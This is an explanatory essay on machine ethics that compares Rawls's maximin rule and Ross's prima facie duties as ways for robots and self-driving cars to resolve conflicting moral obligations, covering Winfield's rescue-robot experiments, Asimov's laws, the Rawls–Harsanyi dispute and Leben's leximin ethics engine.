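# Maximin and Prima Facie Duties in Machine Ethics: How Robots Might Decide When Moral Obligations Conflict

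## When a robot's obligations conflict

Machine ethics, a field shared by philosophy and computer science, studies how to build machines that treat people in morally acceptable ways. One of its oldest problems is what a machine should do when it cannot meet all its moral obligations. Two proposals come from twentieth-century moral philosophy. The maximin rule, which the American philosopher John Rawls used in his theory of justice, is to choose the action under which the worst-off person fares best. The theory of prima facie duties, which the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930, holds that several duties can apply at once and that one should follow the weightiest in the circumstances. Researchers have turned both into algorithms, the first mainly for self-driving cars and the second mainly for medical advice and care robots.

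### What a conflict is

An agent's moral obligations conflict when no available action meets them all. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines this in a form that a program can check. For each obligation, the program finds the set of actions that conform to it in the current state, and two obligations conflict when their sets have no action in common. In the paper's example, a robot on a bridge must rescue people from the water and must not push anyone off. If a bystander blocks the only way across, no action meets both obligations.

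A user's order can conflict with a robot's moral obligations. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) compared five designs for agents whose assigned task conflicts with moral obligations that arise along the way. The designs differed in how many rescues they achieved, how often they finished the task and how well they followed norms.

Some conflicts are easy. In Plato's *Republic* a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind; he ought to return what he borrowed and he ought to protect people from harm, and nobody hesitates over which matters more. Terrance McConnell, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, therefore keeps the term "genuine dilemma" for conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other. Whether any such dilemmas exist is an old dispute, and a short argument shows why it matters to a programmer. Write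 O(A) for "the agent ought to do A", and suppose that O(A) and O(B) are both true although the agent cannot do both. Two principles look harmless:

- If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
- If the agent ought to do something, the agent can do it.

The first principle yields O(A and B), and the second then implies that the agent can do both, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot. A system that accepts both principles and treats every obligation as a final verdict will therefore derive a contradiction from any conflict. One way to avoid this is to deny that the obligations are final verdicts. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes prima facie oughts, which carry weight but can be overridden by stronger considerations, from the all-things-considered ought reached by weighing them. Both conflicting obligations are then real, but at most one determines what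 the agent should do.

### Why standing still does not help

A robot cannot always resolve a conflict between its obligations by stopping. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) gives a simple example. A person is walking towards a hole in the ground, and a nearby robot has four possible moves. The robot simulates each one and scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

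| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person, who stops short of the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Standing still is one more row in the table, and for the person it is as bad as the worst of the others.

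The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, hold that machines should make no autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagree about the right answer. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reply that deciding not to act also matters morally, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows, and that keeping machines idle forgoes benefits they could bring, such as preventing accidents with self-driving cars. The Andersons' position seems sound enough as a rule about which machines to put into service, but it is much less help to a machine already operating. Susan Leigh Anderson had herself noted, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, that an autonomous machine without an answer would either be unable to act or would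 decide arbitrarily, and she found both unsatisfactory.

In a laboratory experiment, Winfield and his co-workers gave a small wheeled robot a rule that selects whichever action leaves the human in least danger, and used other robots as stand-ins for people. When one stand-in headed for a virtual hole, the robot intercepted it every time. When two headed for the hole from equal distances, it rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs, both in 9%, and neither in roughly 14 runs. In one of the failures, the robot tried to reach both and got to neither. The successes were largely luck, because small differences in starting position and timing made one stand-in appear to be in danger first. Picking one stand-in at random and sticking with that choice would probably have worked better, because the rule had no way to choose between two people in equal danger.

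### Two kinds of conflict

The two stand-ins had competing claims under the same obligation. Many conflicts in the literature on self-driving cars have this form, and one of them recurs throughout the debate over maximin. In that case, a car cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrians ahead; if it swerves, it hits a wall and endangers its own passenger. The car must therefore decide whom to endanger, and by how much. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes the interests of the people affected in such cases as "jointly unsatisfiable".

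In the other recurring situation, a robot's duties to a single person conflict. For example, a care robot brings a patient her medicine and she refuses it, so her welfare conflicts with her wishes. The robot can remind her again, accept the refusal, or notify the doctor in charge. The Andersons programmed a version of this situation into Nao, a small humanoid robot, which had to balance three duties: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of going without it, and respecting the patient's own choice.

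McConnell makes nearly the same distinction between conflicts that arise within one moral rule and conflicts between different rules, and it explains why the two proposals suit different problems. One rule may outweigh another, but a rule cannot override itself, so when a single rule creates both demands, as when a robot can save only one of two people, the robot needs a way to compare the people. Derek Leben built the algorithm in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) for that purpose. It takes each person's estimated chance of survival under each action and applies maximin. Ross's theory addresses conflicts between different rules, and the Andersons adopted it for the case of the patient and her medicine.

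The distinction between conflicts among people's interests and conflicts among moral considerations is not perfectly sharp. In another of the Andersons' examples, two residents of a care home want the television remote at the same moment, and the robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. A duty of fairness settles this conflict between people. In a case from Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and a self-driving car can either brake, in which case the crowd dies, or ram the motorcyclist and deflect the skid. The interests of different people compete here, but so do two kinds of moral consideration, because ramming would kill someone and braking would only allow deaths to happen.

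The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that cars will seldom face such a choice, because a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision will seldom be in a dilemma, and a car fast enough to be in one will seldom have the control to decide. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but compares these cases with the ideal gas law, which describes gases that do not exist yet is still useful for predicting how real gases behave. A simplified case isolates one feature, such as the difference between killing and letting die, to test whether it matters. If it matters there, it presumably matters in messier traffic too. This argument supports using such cases to find out what a car's software should take into account, but not treating them as a sample of what happens on roads.

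### Explicit principles and built-in safety

Most machines that behave safely contain no moral principles. A cash machine checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals, and an aircraft's warning system sounds when the ground is near. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor calls these implicit ethical agents because their designers built in the right reactions for safety. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation at hand and can work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor ranks machines that merely have moral effects below both kinds, and ranks full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as adult humans do, above them.

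Susan Leigh Anderson distinguishes machines whose designers do the moral reasoning from machines that do it themselves. In the first case, the designer follows a principle and builds limits into the machine accordingly. In the second, the machine chooses by using a principle that was programmed into it or that it learned from judged examples. Such a machine can be recognised in practice by its ability to reach a judgement in a dilemma nobody has put to it before.

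Whether a robot has fixed reactions or explicit principles matters a lot when its obligations conflict. A fixed reaction works as long as the designer foresaw the situation, but when two are triggered together, nothing in them indicates which should take priority. An explicit principle can cover the combination, and people can inspect and evaluate it. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to apply such a principle. Moor compares this to chess programs, which lack awareness but play well because they receive the right information about the game and process it well.

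### Why a fixed ranking fails

The best-known explicit principles for robots are the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The laws are strictly ranked, which settles conflicts between different laws, though not always well. In a later Asimov story, bullies order a robot to take itself apart. The robot has to obey, and it cannot defend itself without hurting them.

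A more serious problem with ranking is that it gives no answer when every action harms someone. In the car case, braking injures the pedestrians and swerving injures the passenger, so the First Law forbids both. Coasting on without braking is no better. The lower laws cannot settle the choice, because they apply only among actions the First Law permits. This is again a conflict within a single rule, this time the highest-ranked one, so adding more laws below it does not help. A fixed order is also implausible between different rules. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but a grave promise can outweigh a trivial harm. McConnell notes that for most pairs of moral rules, neither always takes priority.

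Asimov's laws are written in English, so until recently nobody could program them into a robot. Language models have removed that obstacle. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, placed written rules in a model's prompt and asked it whether a given instruction to a robot violated them. With Asimov's laws as the rules, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judges 85.1% of the time, against 83.6% when it had no rules and only had to judge whether the instruction was desirable. Most of the instructions were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles conflicts. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a robot that follows the First Law to the letter might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The researchers' automatic procedure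 for amending rules softened the law to one of minimising harm. The amended law permits the surgery, where all the harms and benefits fall on one person, but it doesn't specify how to compare harm to one person with harm to another, as the car must. The researchers leave detecting and resolving conflicts between rules to future work.

### Four tests and a common rival

What would a better theory have to achieve? Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, set four tests for any theory meant to guide action:

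- Consistency: the theory never makes the same action, in the same circumstances, both right and wrong.
- Completeness: it yields an answer in any ethical dilemma the agent might face.
- Practicality: an agent can actually follow it.
- Agreement with intuition: the actions it requires and forbids match the judgement of expert ethicists.

Asimov's laws fail the second test, completeness, as soon as every option harms someone. Completeness can also conflict with the fourth test, because it requires an answer even where the experts disagree and there is no agreed judgement to check the answer against. Susan Leigh Anderson had already relaxed the completeness requirement somewhat in her paper on Asimov, writing that a machine's ethics cannot be more complete than accepted ethical theory, but she would not relax consistency.

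Act utilitarianism does well on the first three tests. It holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined good and bad as pleasure and displeasure, and Anderson and colleagues wrote a program called JEREMY that applies his version of the theory. For each action and each person affected, the user enters a rough level of pleasure, from 2 (very pleasurable) to -2 (very displeasurable), and its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two, adds up the products for everyone affected, and selects the action with the highest total. A machine may follow the theory better than a person, because it calculates exactly and doesn't favour anyone.

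JEREMY has trouble with the fourth test. Suppose an action has a middling chance of being somewhat pleasurable for four people and is very likely to be very displeasurable for a fifth. The four contribute 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2, the fifth contributes -2 × 0.8 = -1.6, and the total is 0.4. If the alternative leaves all five at zero, JEREMY selects the action that makes one person miserable for the mild enjoyment of the rest. The result is starker when lives are at stake, as in Keeling's case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. If the amount of harm were all that mattered, the surgeon would be obliged to do it, but most people think it would be a serious wrong.

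A utilitarian can answer by widening what counts as a bad outcome. Keeling points out that the payoffs in an expected utility calculation, which multiplies each possible payoff of an action by its probability and adds the results, can reflect whether a person was killed or merely allowed to die. This change gives up the claim that only pleasure and harm matter, and it still allows many small gains to outweigh one person's ruin. Maximin and Ross's theory depart from act utilitarianism in different ways. Maximin can keep a single measure of how well each person fares, but it does not add the scores together. In Ross's theory, good and bad consequences count, but a promise or a past wrong can also create an obligation.

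## The maximin rule and the case Rawls made for it

Maximin began as advice for one person who has to choose an action without knowing what will happen. The result of each action also depends on circumstances outside her control. Let u(a, s) be her payoff if she takes action a and circumstance s obtains. For each action, she finds the lowest value of u(a, s) across all the circumstances, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The name is short for *maximum minimorum*, Latin for "the greatest of the least."

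Rawls illustrates the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | -7 | 8 | 12 | -7 |
| Second | -8 | 7 | 14 | -8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin selects the third decision because it brings in at least $500 whatever happens. (The 1999 edition prints that 5 as -5, but Rawls's commentary calls it a gain, and maximin selects the third decision either way.) The calculation does not use the probabilities of the circumstances. If all three are equally likely, this does no harm, because the third decision also has the highest average, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. But if circumstance 3 has a probability of 80% and the other two 10% each, the averages are $970, $1,110 and $750, and a person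 who maximises her expected payoff takes the second decision, which maximin ranks last.

### From circumstances to people

Maximin becomes a principle for distributing goods when people replace the circumstances. Each row is then an action profile, and its lowest number belongs to the person who fares worst. Here are three invented profiles.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Lowest payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
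| A | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

Maximising the sum selects B. Maximin rejects B because it leaves Ann with 1, and would do so even if Ben and Cleo got thousands. In *Rawls versus Bentham*, the economist Amartya Sen attributed the disagreement to maximin ignoring differences in welfare and utilitarianism ignoring levels. If the table gave Ann 10 more points under every action, she would no longer be badly off. The ranking by sums would stay the same, but maximin would switch to B, whose lowest payoff would now be 10.

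Maximin ranks A and C equally, although C is better for Ben and Cleo and no worse for Ann. Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, fixes this by sorting the payoffs in each profile from lowest to highest and comparing the sorted lists place by place. The profile with the higher payoff at the first place where they differ ranks higher. A gives 4, 4, 5 and C gives 4, 6, 7, so C ranks above A because its second-lowest payoff is larger. The idea comes from welfare economics, which ranks states of society by how well people fare in them. Sen proposed it in 1970, and Rawls took it up as the "lexical difference principle". Shenoy and Martin describe his version as first maximising the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, where that is equal, that of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off.

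Leximin still ties when two sorted lists are identical, which is not rare for a robot. If a robot can reach only one of two people, and whoever it reaches has a 0.9 chance of survival while the other has none, both profiles sort to 0, 0.9. When Winfield's robot was halfway between two stand-ins heading for the hole, leximin would have helped it no more than its existing rule did. The tie-break also leaves maximin just as strict, since leximin prefers 4, 5, 5 to 4, 4.9, 1,000.

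### The argument from the original position

Rawls's best-known argument for giving the worst-off person so much weight is a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes people who must choose principles of justice from a list of the main traditional conceptions. Behind a "veil of ignorance", they don't know their personal characteristics, their ideas of a good life or the historical circumstances of their society, but they do know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences. Because they can't tell which principles would favour them, they can't tailor the choice to their own advantage.

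Rawls used the device to defend two principles. One guarantees equal basic liberties to everyone. The other permits social and economic inequalities only if people have a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities work to the benefit of the least advantaged; this last requirement is the difference principle. The main rival is the principle of average utility, which tells a society to make the average level of well-being as high as possible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

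1. The right principles of justice are those that rational people would choose in the original position.
2. If a choice has certain special features, it is rational to make it by maximin.
3. The original position has those features to a very high degree.
4. The worst position that the two principles allow is better than the worst that average utility allows.
5. People in the original position would therefore choose the two principles.

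Rawls took the special features in premises 2 and 3 from the economist William Fellner. There are three:

- **No reliable probabilities.** Maximin ignores likelihoods, so there must be a reason to discount them. Knowledge of them has to be impossible or, at best, extremely insecure.
- **Little to gain above the guaranteed minimum.** The person choosing cares very little, if at all, for anything beyond what maximin secures for her.
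- **Intolerable alternatives.** The options that maximin rejects could turn out in ways one can hardly accept.

Rawls argued that people behind the veil cannot estimate their chances of ending up rich or poor, or even list the kinds of society they might find themselves in. The two principles guarantee a minimum that includes their basic liberties, which they would not gamble for more money. The principle of average utility might, in some conditions, justify seriously restricting some people's liberty for the sake of larger benefits to others. The two principles are thus what someone would choose if her enemy were going to assign her place in society. Rawls added that the parties do not believe in any such enemy, since they should not reason from false premises.

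Rawls did not think maximin was sensible in general, and he gave a counterexample. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because its worst payoff, 1/n, is more than 0. That may be reasonable when n is 2, but when n is 1,000 it means giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least 1/1,000. Rawls agreed that the choice becomes irrational at some point as n grows.

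### The difference principle and single choices

The difference principle has the form of maximin. Mongin and Pivato define it operationally as society's use of the maximin criterion to evaluate inequalities. But Rawls added restrictions that a bare rule for comparing profiles lacks. The principle applies to what he called the basic structure, the political and economic institutions that shape people's whole lives. It compares representative members of social groups by their lifetime share of primary goods, such as income and wealth. And it operates only once equal liberty and fair opportunity are in place.

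He also argued for it without relying on the three conditions. People behind the veil have no reason to accept less than an equal share and no way to demand more, so they begin with equal division. They then notice that some inequalities, such as higher pay for demanding work, could leave everyone better off. Since equality is the fallback, those who would gain least have something like a veto over any inequality that doesn't help them too.

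These limits matter most when Rawls answers the objection about extreme cases. He conceded that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. Part of his reply was that the case can't arise, because open competition, education and equal opportunity tend to reduce large disparities, and nobody in a real economy can shift arbitrary sums from one group to another. That may well be right for tax policy. But a robot choosing between two manoeuvres has no such institutions to limit its options, which depend on speed, distance and friction. Some of those options could easily impose a tiny loss on one person and bring a very large gain to another.

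### The flight to Chicago

Harsanyi, an economist who also liked the original position and had used a version of it before Rawls, made the most forceful attack on Rawls's use of maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she must fly there by the next day to take it. If she stays, the worst result is a poor job, while if she flies, it is death in a crash. Under maximin, she should stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the better job.

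Suppose the poor job is worth 50, the excellent one 100, and death -100,000. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, flying has an expected utility of about 99.9, compared with 50 for staying. Staying would be the better choice only if the risk exceeded roughly one in 2,000. Maximin rejects the flight whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. Harsanyi adds that a person who consistently followed the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

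This objection succeeds against maximin as a general rule, and Rawls never disputed it. The traveller has a good idea of the probabilities and cares a lot about the difference between the jobs, so two of Rawls's three conditions fail. Harsanyi's case against Rawls therefore rests on the further claim that people in the original position should use a decision rule that gives reasonable results wherever people face uncertainty, because the original position is supposed to reveal what rational people would choose. Harsanyi says that when maximin looks sensible, it does so only because it gives roughly the same answer as expected utility.

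Harsanyi also attacks the difference principle directly. He imagines a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, while common sense favors treating the patient whom the drug would restore to health.

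This example is weaker than it looks because the answer depends on what the payoffs measure. Suppose pneumonia kills whoever goes untreated, and the payoffs are years of life remaining. Treating the healthy patient yields, say, 40 years for that patient and 0 for the cancer patient, while treating the cancer patient yields 0 and 0.5. The lowest payoff is 0 in both cases, so leximin compares the next lowest, 40 and 0.5, and favours treating the healthy patient. Harsanyi's verdict follows only if the cancer patient counts as worse off on some wider measure, such as the quality of her life as a whole. Anyone who programs maximin into a machine must also decide what the payoffs measure.

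In another of Harsanyi's cases, which is harder to answer, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but society can pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most gifted members. Because the treatment does raise the minimum, the difference principle requires it, whatever the others lose. Rawls defended such priorities with Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. Harsanyi replies that refusing someone a resource they had no prior claim to isn't using them. If it were, he argues, ignoring a student's urgent need for the sake of someone else's trivial one would also be using the student.

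### Equal chances behind the veil

Harsanyi's alternative keeps the veil and changes the decision rule. A person chooses between two social arrangements on the assumption that she has the same chance, 1/n, of turning out to be any of the n people in them, with that person's tastes as well as position. She then maximises her expected utility. If the people's utilities are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, her expectation is

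(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n,

which is the average utility of the group. Applied to Ann, Ben and Cleo, the calculation gives about 4.3 for A, 7 for B and 5.7 for C. Harsanyi's chooser takes B and accepts a one-in-three chance of being Ann.

Rawls gave this same derivation in his book. He accepted that people who had no information but insisted on using probabilities should treat the possibilities as equally likely. But he rejected using probabilities that rest on no evidence, especially for a decision that people must later justify to their descendants.

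Harsanyi answers that nobody who makes choices can avoid probabilities. Someone might be offered a choice between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If she takes the first, she is treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half, and if she takes the second, she is treating it as at most one half. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil acts as if she were almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, which she has no justification for thinking. All the descendants except the worst-off could also complain that an ancestor had given away too much of their prospects.

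The betting argument seems right about behaviour, but it doesn't quite answer Rawls's point. A choice can be described in terms of a probability even if the chooser has no good grounds for that probability. Harsanyi remarks in a footnote that the equal chances may instead express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight at the outset. Lack of evidence is then no objection to them, because they aren't estimates, but the result depends less on decision theory than it appeared to.

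Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, concludes that whether each version of the original position allows or forbids probabilities follows from the ideal it models. Rawls's version models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's models an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. Others take positions in between. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for example, uses recent work on attitudes to risk to argue that the interests of the worse-off matter more, though not absolutely. She would sometimes, but not always, favour a smaller benefit to the worse-off over a larger one to the better-off.

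### Rawls's defence of 1974

Rawls had seen some of these criticisms before they appeared in print. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he undertook to defend the standard without relying on the rule. The Chicago flight doesn't affect that defense, since it is an objection only to the rule. He replied to the medical examples, in a passage Harsanyi quotes, that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", so it was never meant for deciding how a doctor should treat patients.

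In his postscript, Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense". He says his examples have nothing to do with scale, since a health service must also decide whether several hundred thousand patients who would benefit greatly should come before the most hopelessly ill. He also asks above what number of people the principles of morality would change, and why. The health service example has some force, because a health service is one of the institutions Rawls was writing about. But the question about numbers doesn't address Rawls's distinction, which was between institutions and individual decisions. A society of fifty people has institutions, unlike a motorway pile-up involving the same number.

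In a longer reply the same year to the critics Alexander and Musgrave, Rawls (1974) argued that the parties' aversion to risk is a consequence of the original position, not an assumption about their psychology. He also appealed to the "strains of commitment". The parties make a permanent agreement, so they must be able to keep it in good faith whatever position they turn out to occupy. A gambler who loses can try to recover, but someone who agrees to average utility and then loses her freedom of religion because of it has promised not to try to get it back.

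Rawls's later restatements narrowed the role of maximin further. He came to think that the argument from the three conditions, the best-known argument for maximin, strongly supports the equal basic liberties but gives little support to the difference principle, which applies maximin to the distribution of income. He based that principle instead on reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should not gain at the expense of the worse-off.

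Critics still dispute that people behind the veil have no usable probabilities and that they would care little about anything above the guaranteed minimum. Utilitarians also deny that their principle would permit intolerable institutions in any realistic society. Rawls had offered that possibility as an illustration and said he did not need to settle whether it would arise. Others doubt the method itself, and *Original Position Arguments* reports an emerging view that such arguments help to sort out intuitions about fair procedure even if they cannot single out one principle of justice. Harsanyi was willing to keep maximin as an approximation in research on taxation because it requires less detailed comparisons of utility between people. Researchers using it must establish who is worst off, but not by how much one person's gain exceeds another's loss.

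### Which conditions a robot meets

A self-driving car that estimates each person's chance of survival seems to be in a different situation from someone behind Rawls's veil. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that Rawls rejected maximin for choices under risk, where the probabilities have an objective basis. If the car's estimates are good, its choice does not meet the condition for maximin that there be no reliable probabilities.

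One could answer that the car uses maximin as a standard of fairness between people, not as a way to deal with uncertainty, which it has already included in each person's payoff. The relevant ignorance would then belong to the people affected, who don't know in advance whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian. But this makes Harsanyi's assumption more natural, because an accident involving two people has exactly two positions, whereas Rawls's parties could not even list the positions they might occupy.

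If one manoeuvre gives each of two people a 0.30 chance of survival and another gives one of them 0.25 and the other 0.95, maximin selects the first. A person equally likely to be either of them would have a 0.30 chance of surviving the first manoeuvre and a 0.60 chance of surviving the second. She has much to gain above the guaranteed minimum, so the condition that she care little about such gains also fails. The remaining condition holds only in part. The rejected manoeuvre may well end in a death, but so may the one maximin selects, and Rawls assumed that the cautious option was satisfactory. He later allowed that unreliable probabilities need only be present to some extent, provided that the alternatives are intolerable and the guarantee is reasonably good. A 30% chance of survival does not meet that last requirement.

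The conditions fit better before an emergency begins. Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van that might hide a child. The car's software has no reliable estimate of how likely that is, slowing down would delay it by a few seconds, and not slowing down could kill. The care robot whose patient refuses her medicine may be in a similar position if it cannot estimate how dangerous a missed dose would be and can easily notify the doctor. In both cases, though, a robot that maximised expected utility using any plausible guess at the probabilities would usually choose the same action as one following maximin, as Harsanyi's argument implies.

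Rawls's case for maximin could still partly apply in an emergency if the estimates are poor. A perception system facing an unfamiliar object may give a precise survival chance that nobody has good reason to trust, and Rawls's condition covers extremely insecure knowledge as well as none. But that would be a reason to distrust the payoffs, and maximin depends on them too. An error of a few points about the worst-off person can reverse its choice. A designer who wants to use maximin for collisions needs a different argument for giving the worst-off person priority, and Leben looks for one in the conditions under which self-interested people would cooperate.

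## Leben's maximin algorithm for robots

Derek Leben bases his argument for maximin on a claim about the purpose of morality, not on Rawls's three conditions. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) argues that moral judgements developed, through biological or cultural evolution, because they get self-interested creatures to cooperate. On his account, utilitarianism and its rivals are attempts to turn those judgements into consistent rules, so we can grade them by how well they promote cooperation. In *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked him whether this makes moral rules objectively real. Leben compared them to the fact that smoking is bad for your health, which is real but depends on a goal that people share.

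As evidence for the evolutionary claim, Leben compares two common moral rules to Tit-for-Tat, the computer program that won a tournament held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1979. The programs played a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. Tit-for-Tat cooperated on its first move and then copied the other player's previous move. Leben finds the same pattern in the moral rules, which forbid harming people who have done no harm and permit harming people who have. He admits that this argument is not conclusive. Tit-for-Tat is also useless to a robot that can save only one of two people, since helping either means failing the other, and Leben wants a moral theory that covers those cases too.

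### Three games

Leben calls a situation a cooperation problem when self-interested players can reach a Nash equilibrium that is worse for all of them than some other possible outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. He tests moral theories on three such games. In each cell below, the first player's payoff comes first.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma |
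|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1000 |
| Only the second cooperates | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Neither cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. A utilitarian cooperates because mutual cooperation has a total payoff of 4, while every other outcome totals at most 3. In the "repugnant" version, the highest total is 1,000, and a utilitarian first player would let the second exploit her to reach it. That leaves her worse off than if neither had cooperated, so utilitarianism fails Leben's test.

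The libertarian rule he considers forbids violating anyone's rights without consent and imposes no duty to help. It rules out exploitation in both dilemmas but fails in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after a hare gets one whatever the other does, so he gains nothing at the other's expense and violates no right, and the rule gives him no reason to join the stag hunt. Maximin passes all three tests, because the lowest payoffs in the four outcomes are 2, 0, 0 and 1 in every game.

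Leben goes further and says that leximin, his final version of the rule, produces cooperation in any cooperation game. His proof shows only that leximin never selects an outcome if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. The same is true of choosing the outcome with the highest total payoff. In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, maximin recommends exploitation. Suppose the first player's payoffs stay as they are, but the second is richer and gets 7 for exploiting, 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if neither cooperates and 3 for being exploited. Mutual cooperation then gives 2 and 6, while exploitation of the second player gives 3 and 3. Maximin selects exploitation because its lowest payoff is 3 rather than 2.

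Leben's way of measuring payoffs can solve this problem. He counts changes from each person's prior state. If neither player cooperates in that prior state, cooperation brings changes of +1 and +1, while exploiting the richer player brings +2 and -2, so maximin selects cooperation. This also works in general, because an outcome that is better for everyone has only positive changes, and the lowest change in the outcome maximin selects must be at least as high as the lowest of these. So the claim holds, but only with that baseline.

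Extending the argument from games to collisions is harder to defend. When a car must hit somebody, no action is better for everyone, so a test based on mutual benefit has no bearing on the choice. Leben holds that a rule which succeeds in the games should also settle the dilemmas, but other rules succeed in the games too. One such rule maximises the sum of payoffs among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than before, and maximises the plain sum when there are no such outcomes. It cooperates in all three games, and in an unavoidable collision it saves the greater number. Leben could fairly object that this is really two rules combined, but that objection would appeal to simplicity rather than cooperation.

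Leben also argues from the original position. He concedes to Harsanyi that someone with an equal chance of being any of six people should choose an arrangement that gives one person 120 and the other five nothing over one that gives all six 10. But he prefers a "thick" veil of ignorance, which also hides how many people occupy each position. The chooser then doesn't know whether five people or five million would get nothing, so she cannot calculate an expected payoff, and maximin is the safe choice. A car's sensors, however, do count the people in front of it. Leben hides the number because not knowing it makes everyone's interests identical and so secures more cooperation, which means his second argument relies on his first.

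### What goes into the calculation

Leben models his "ethics engine" on a chess program. A chess program represents the board, maps the possible moves, gives each resulting position a value and picks a move by a fixed rule. The ethics engine represents the people affected and their current share of primary goods, predicts how each action would change those shares, works out each person's gain or loss, and applies leximin. He wants the rule fixed and open to inspection, even if that makes the engine less powerful, so that people can trace why a robot did something that looks insane.

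His first worked example has two people and three actions, with the changes in brackets.

| | Ethan | Sean | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 12 | 34 | |
| First action | 3 (-9) | 4 (-30) | -30 |
| Second action | 33 (+21) | 48 (+14) | +14 |
| Third action | 28 (+16) | 59 (+25) | +16 |

The engine chooses the third action. (The book prints Ethan's 16 as 14, but the third action would still win on the tie-break.) If the engine compared final levels, as Rawls did for social groups, it would choose the second action, which leaves the worst-off person with 33 units rather than 28. Comparing changes instead therefore leaves Ethan with 5 fewer units and Sean, who was already far ahead, with 11 more.

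Leben makes this choice because he thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the lives of others. He imagines one person with a health score of 90 and five with 5. One action would bring everyone to 30, and another would bring the first person to 99 and the rest to 10. Maximin over levels selects the first action, but maximin over changes rejects it because one person would lose 60 points. That seems right for health, but the rule also protects any existing distribution, whatever it is. Leben limits this problem by leaving luxuries out of the calculation, so taxing a rich person's surplus wealth takes away no primary good and does not count as a loss.

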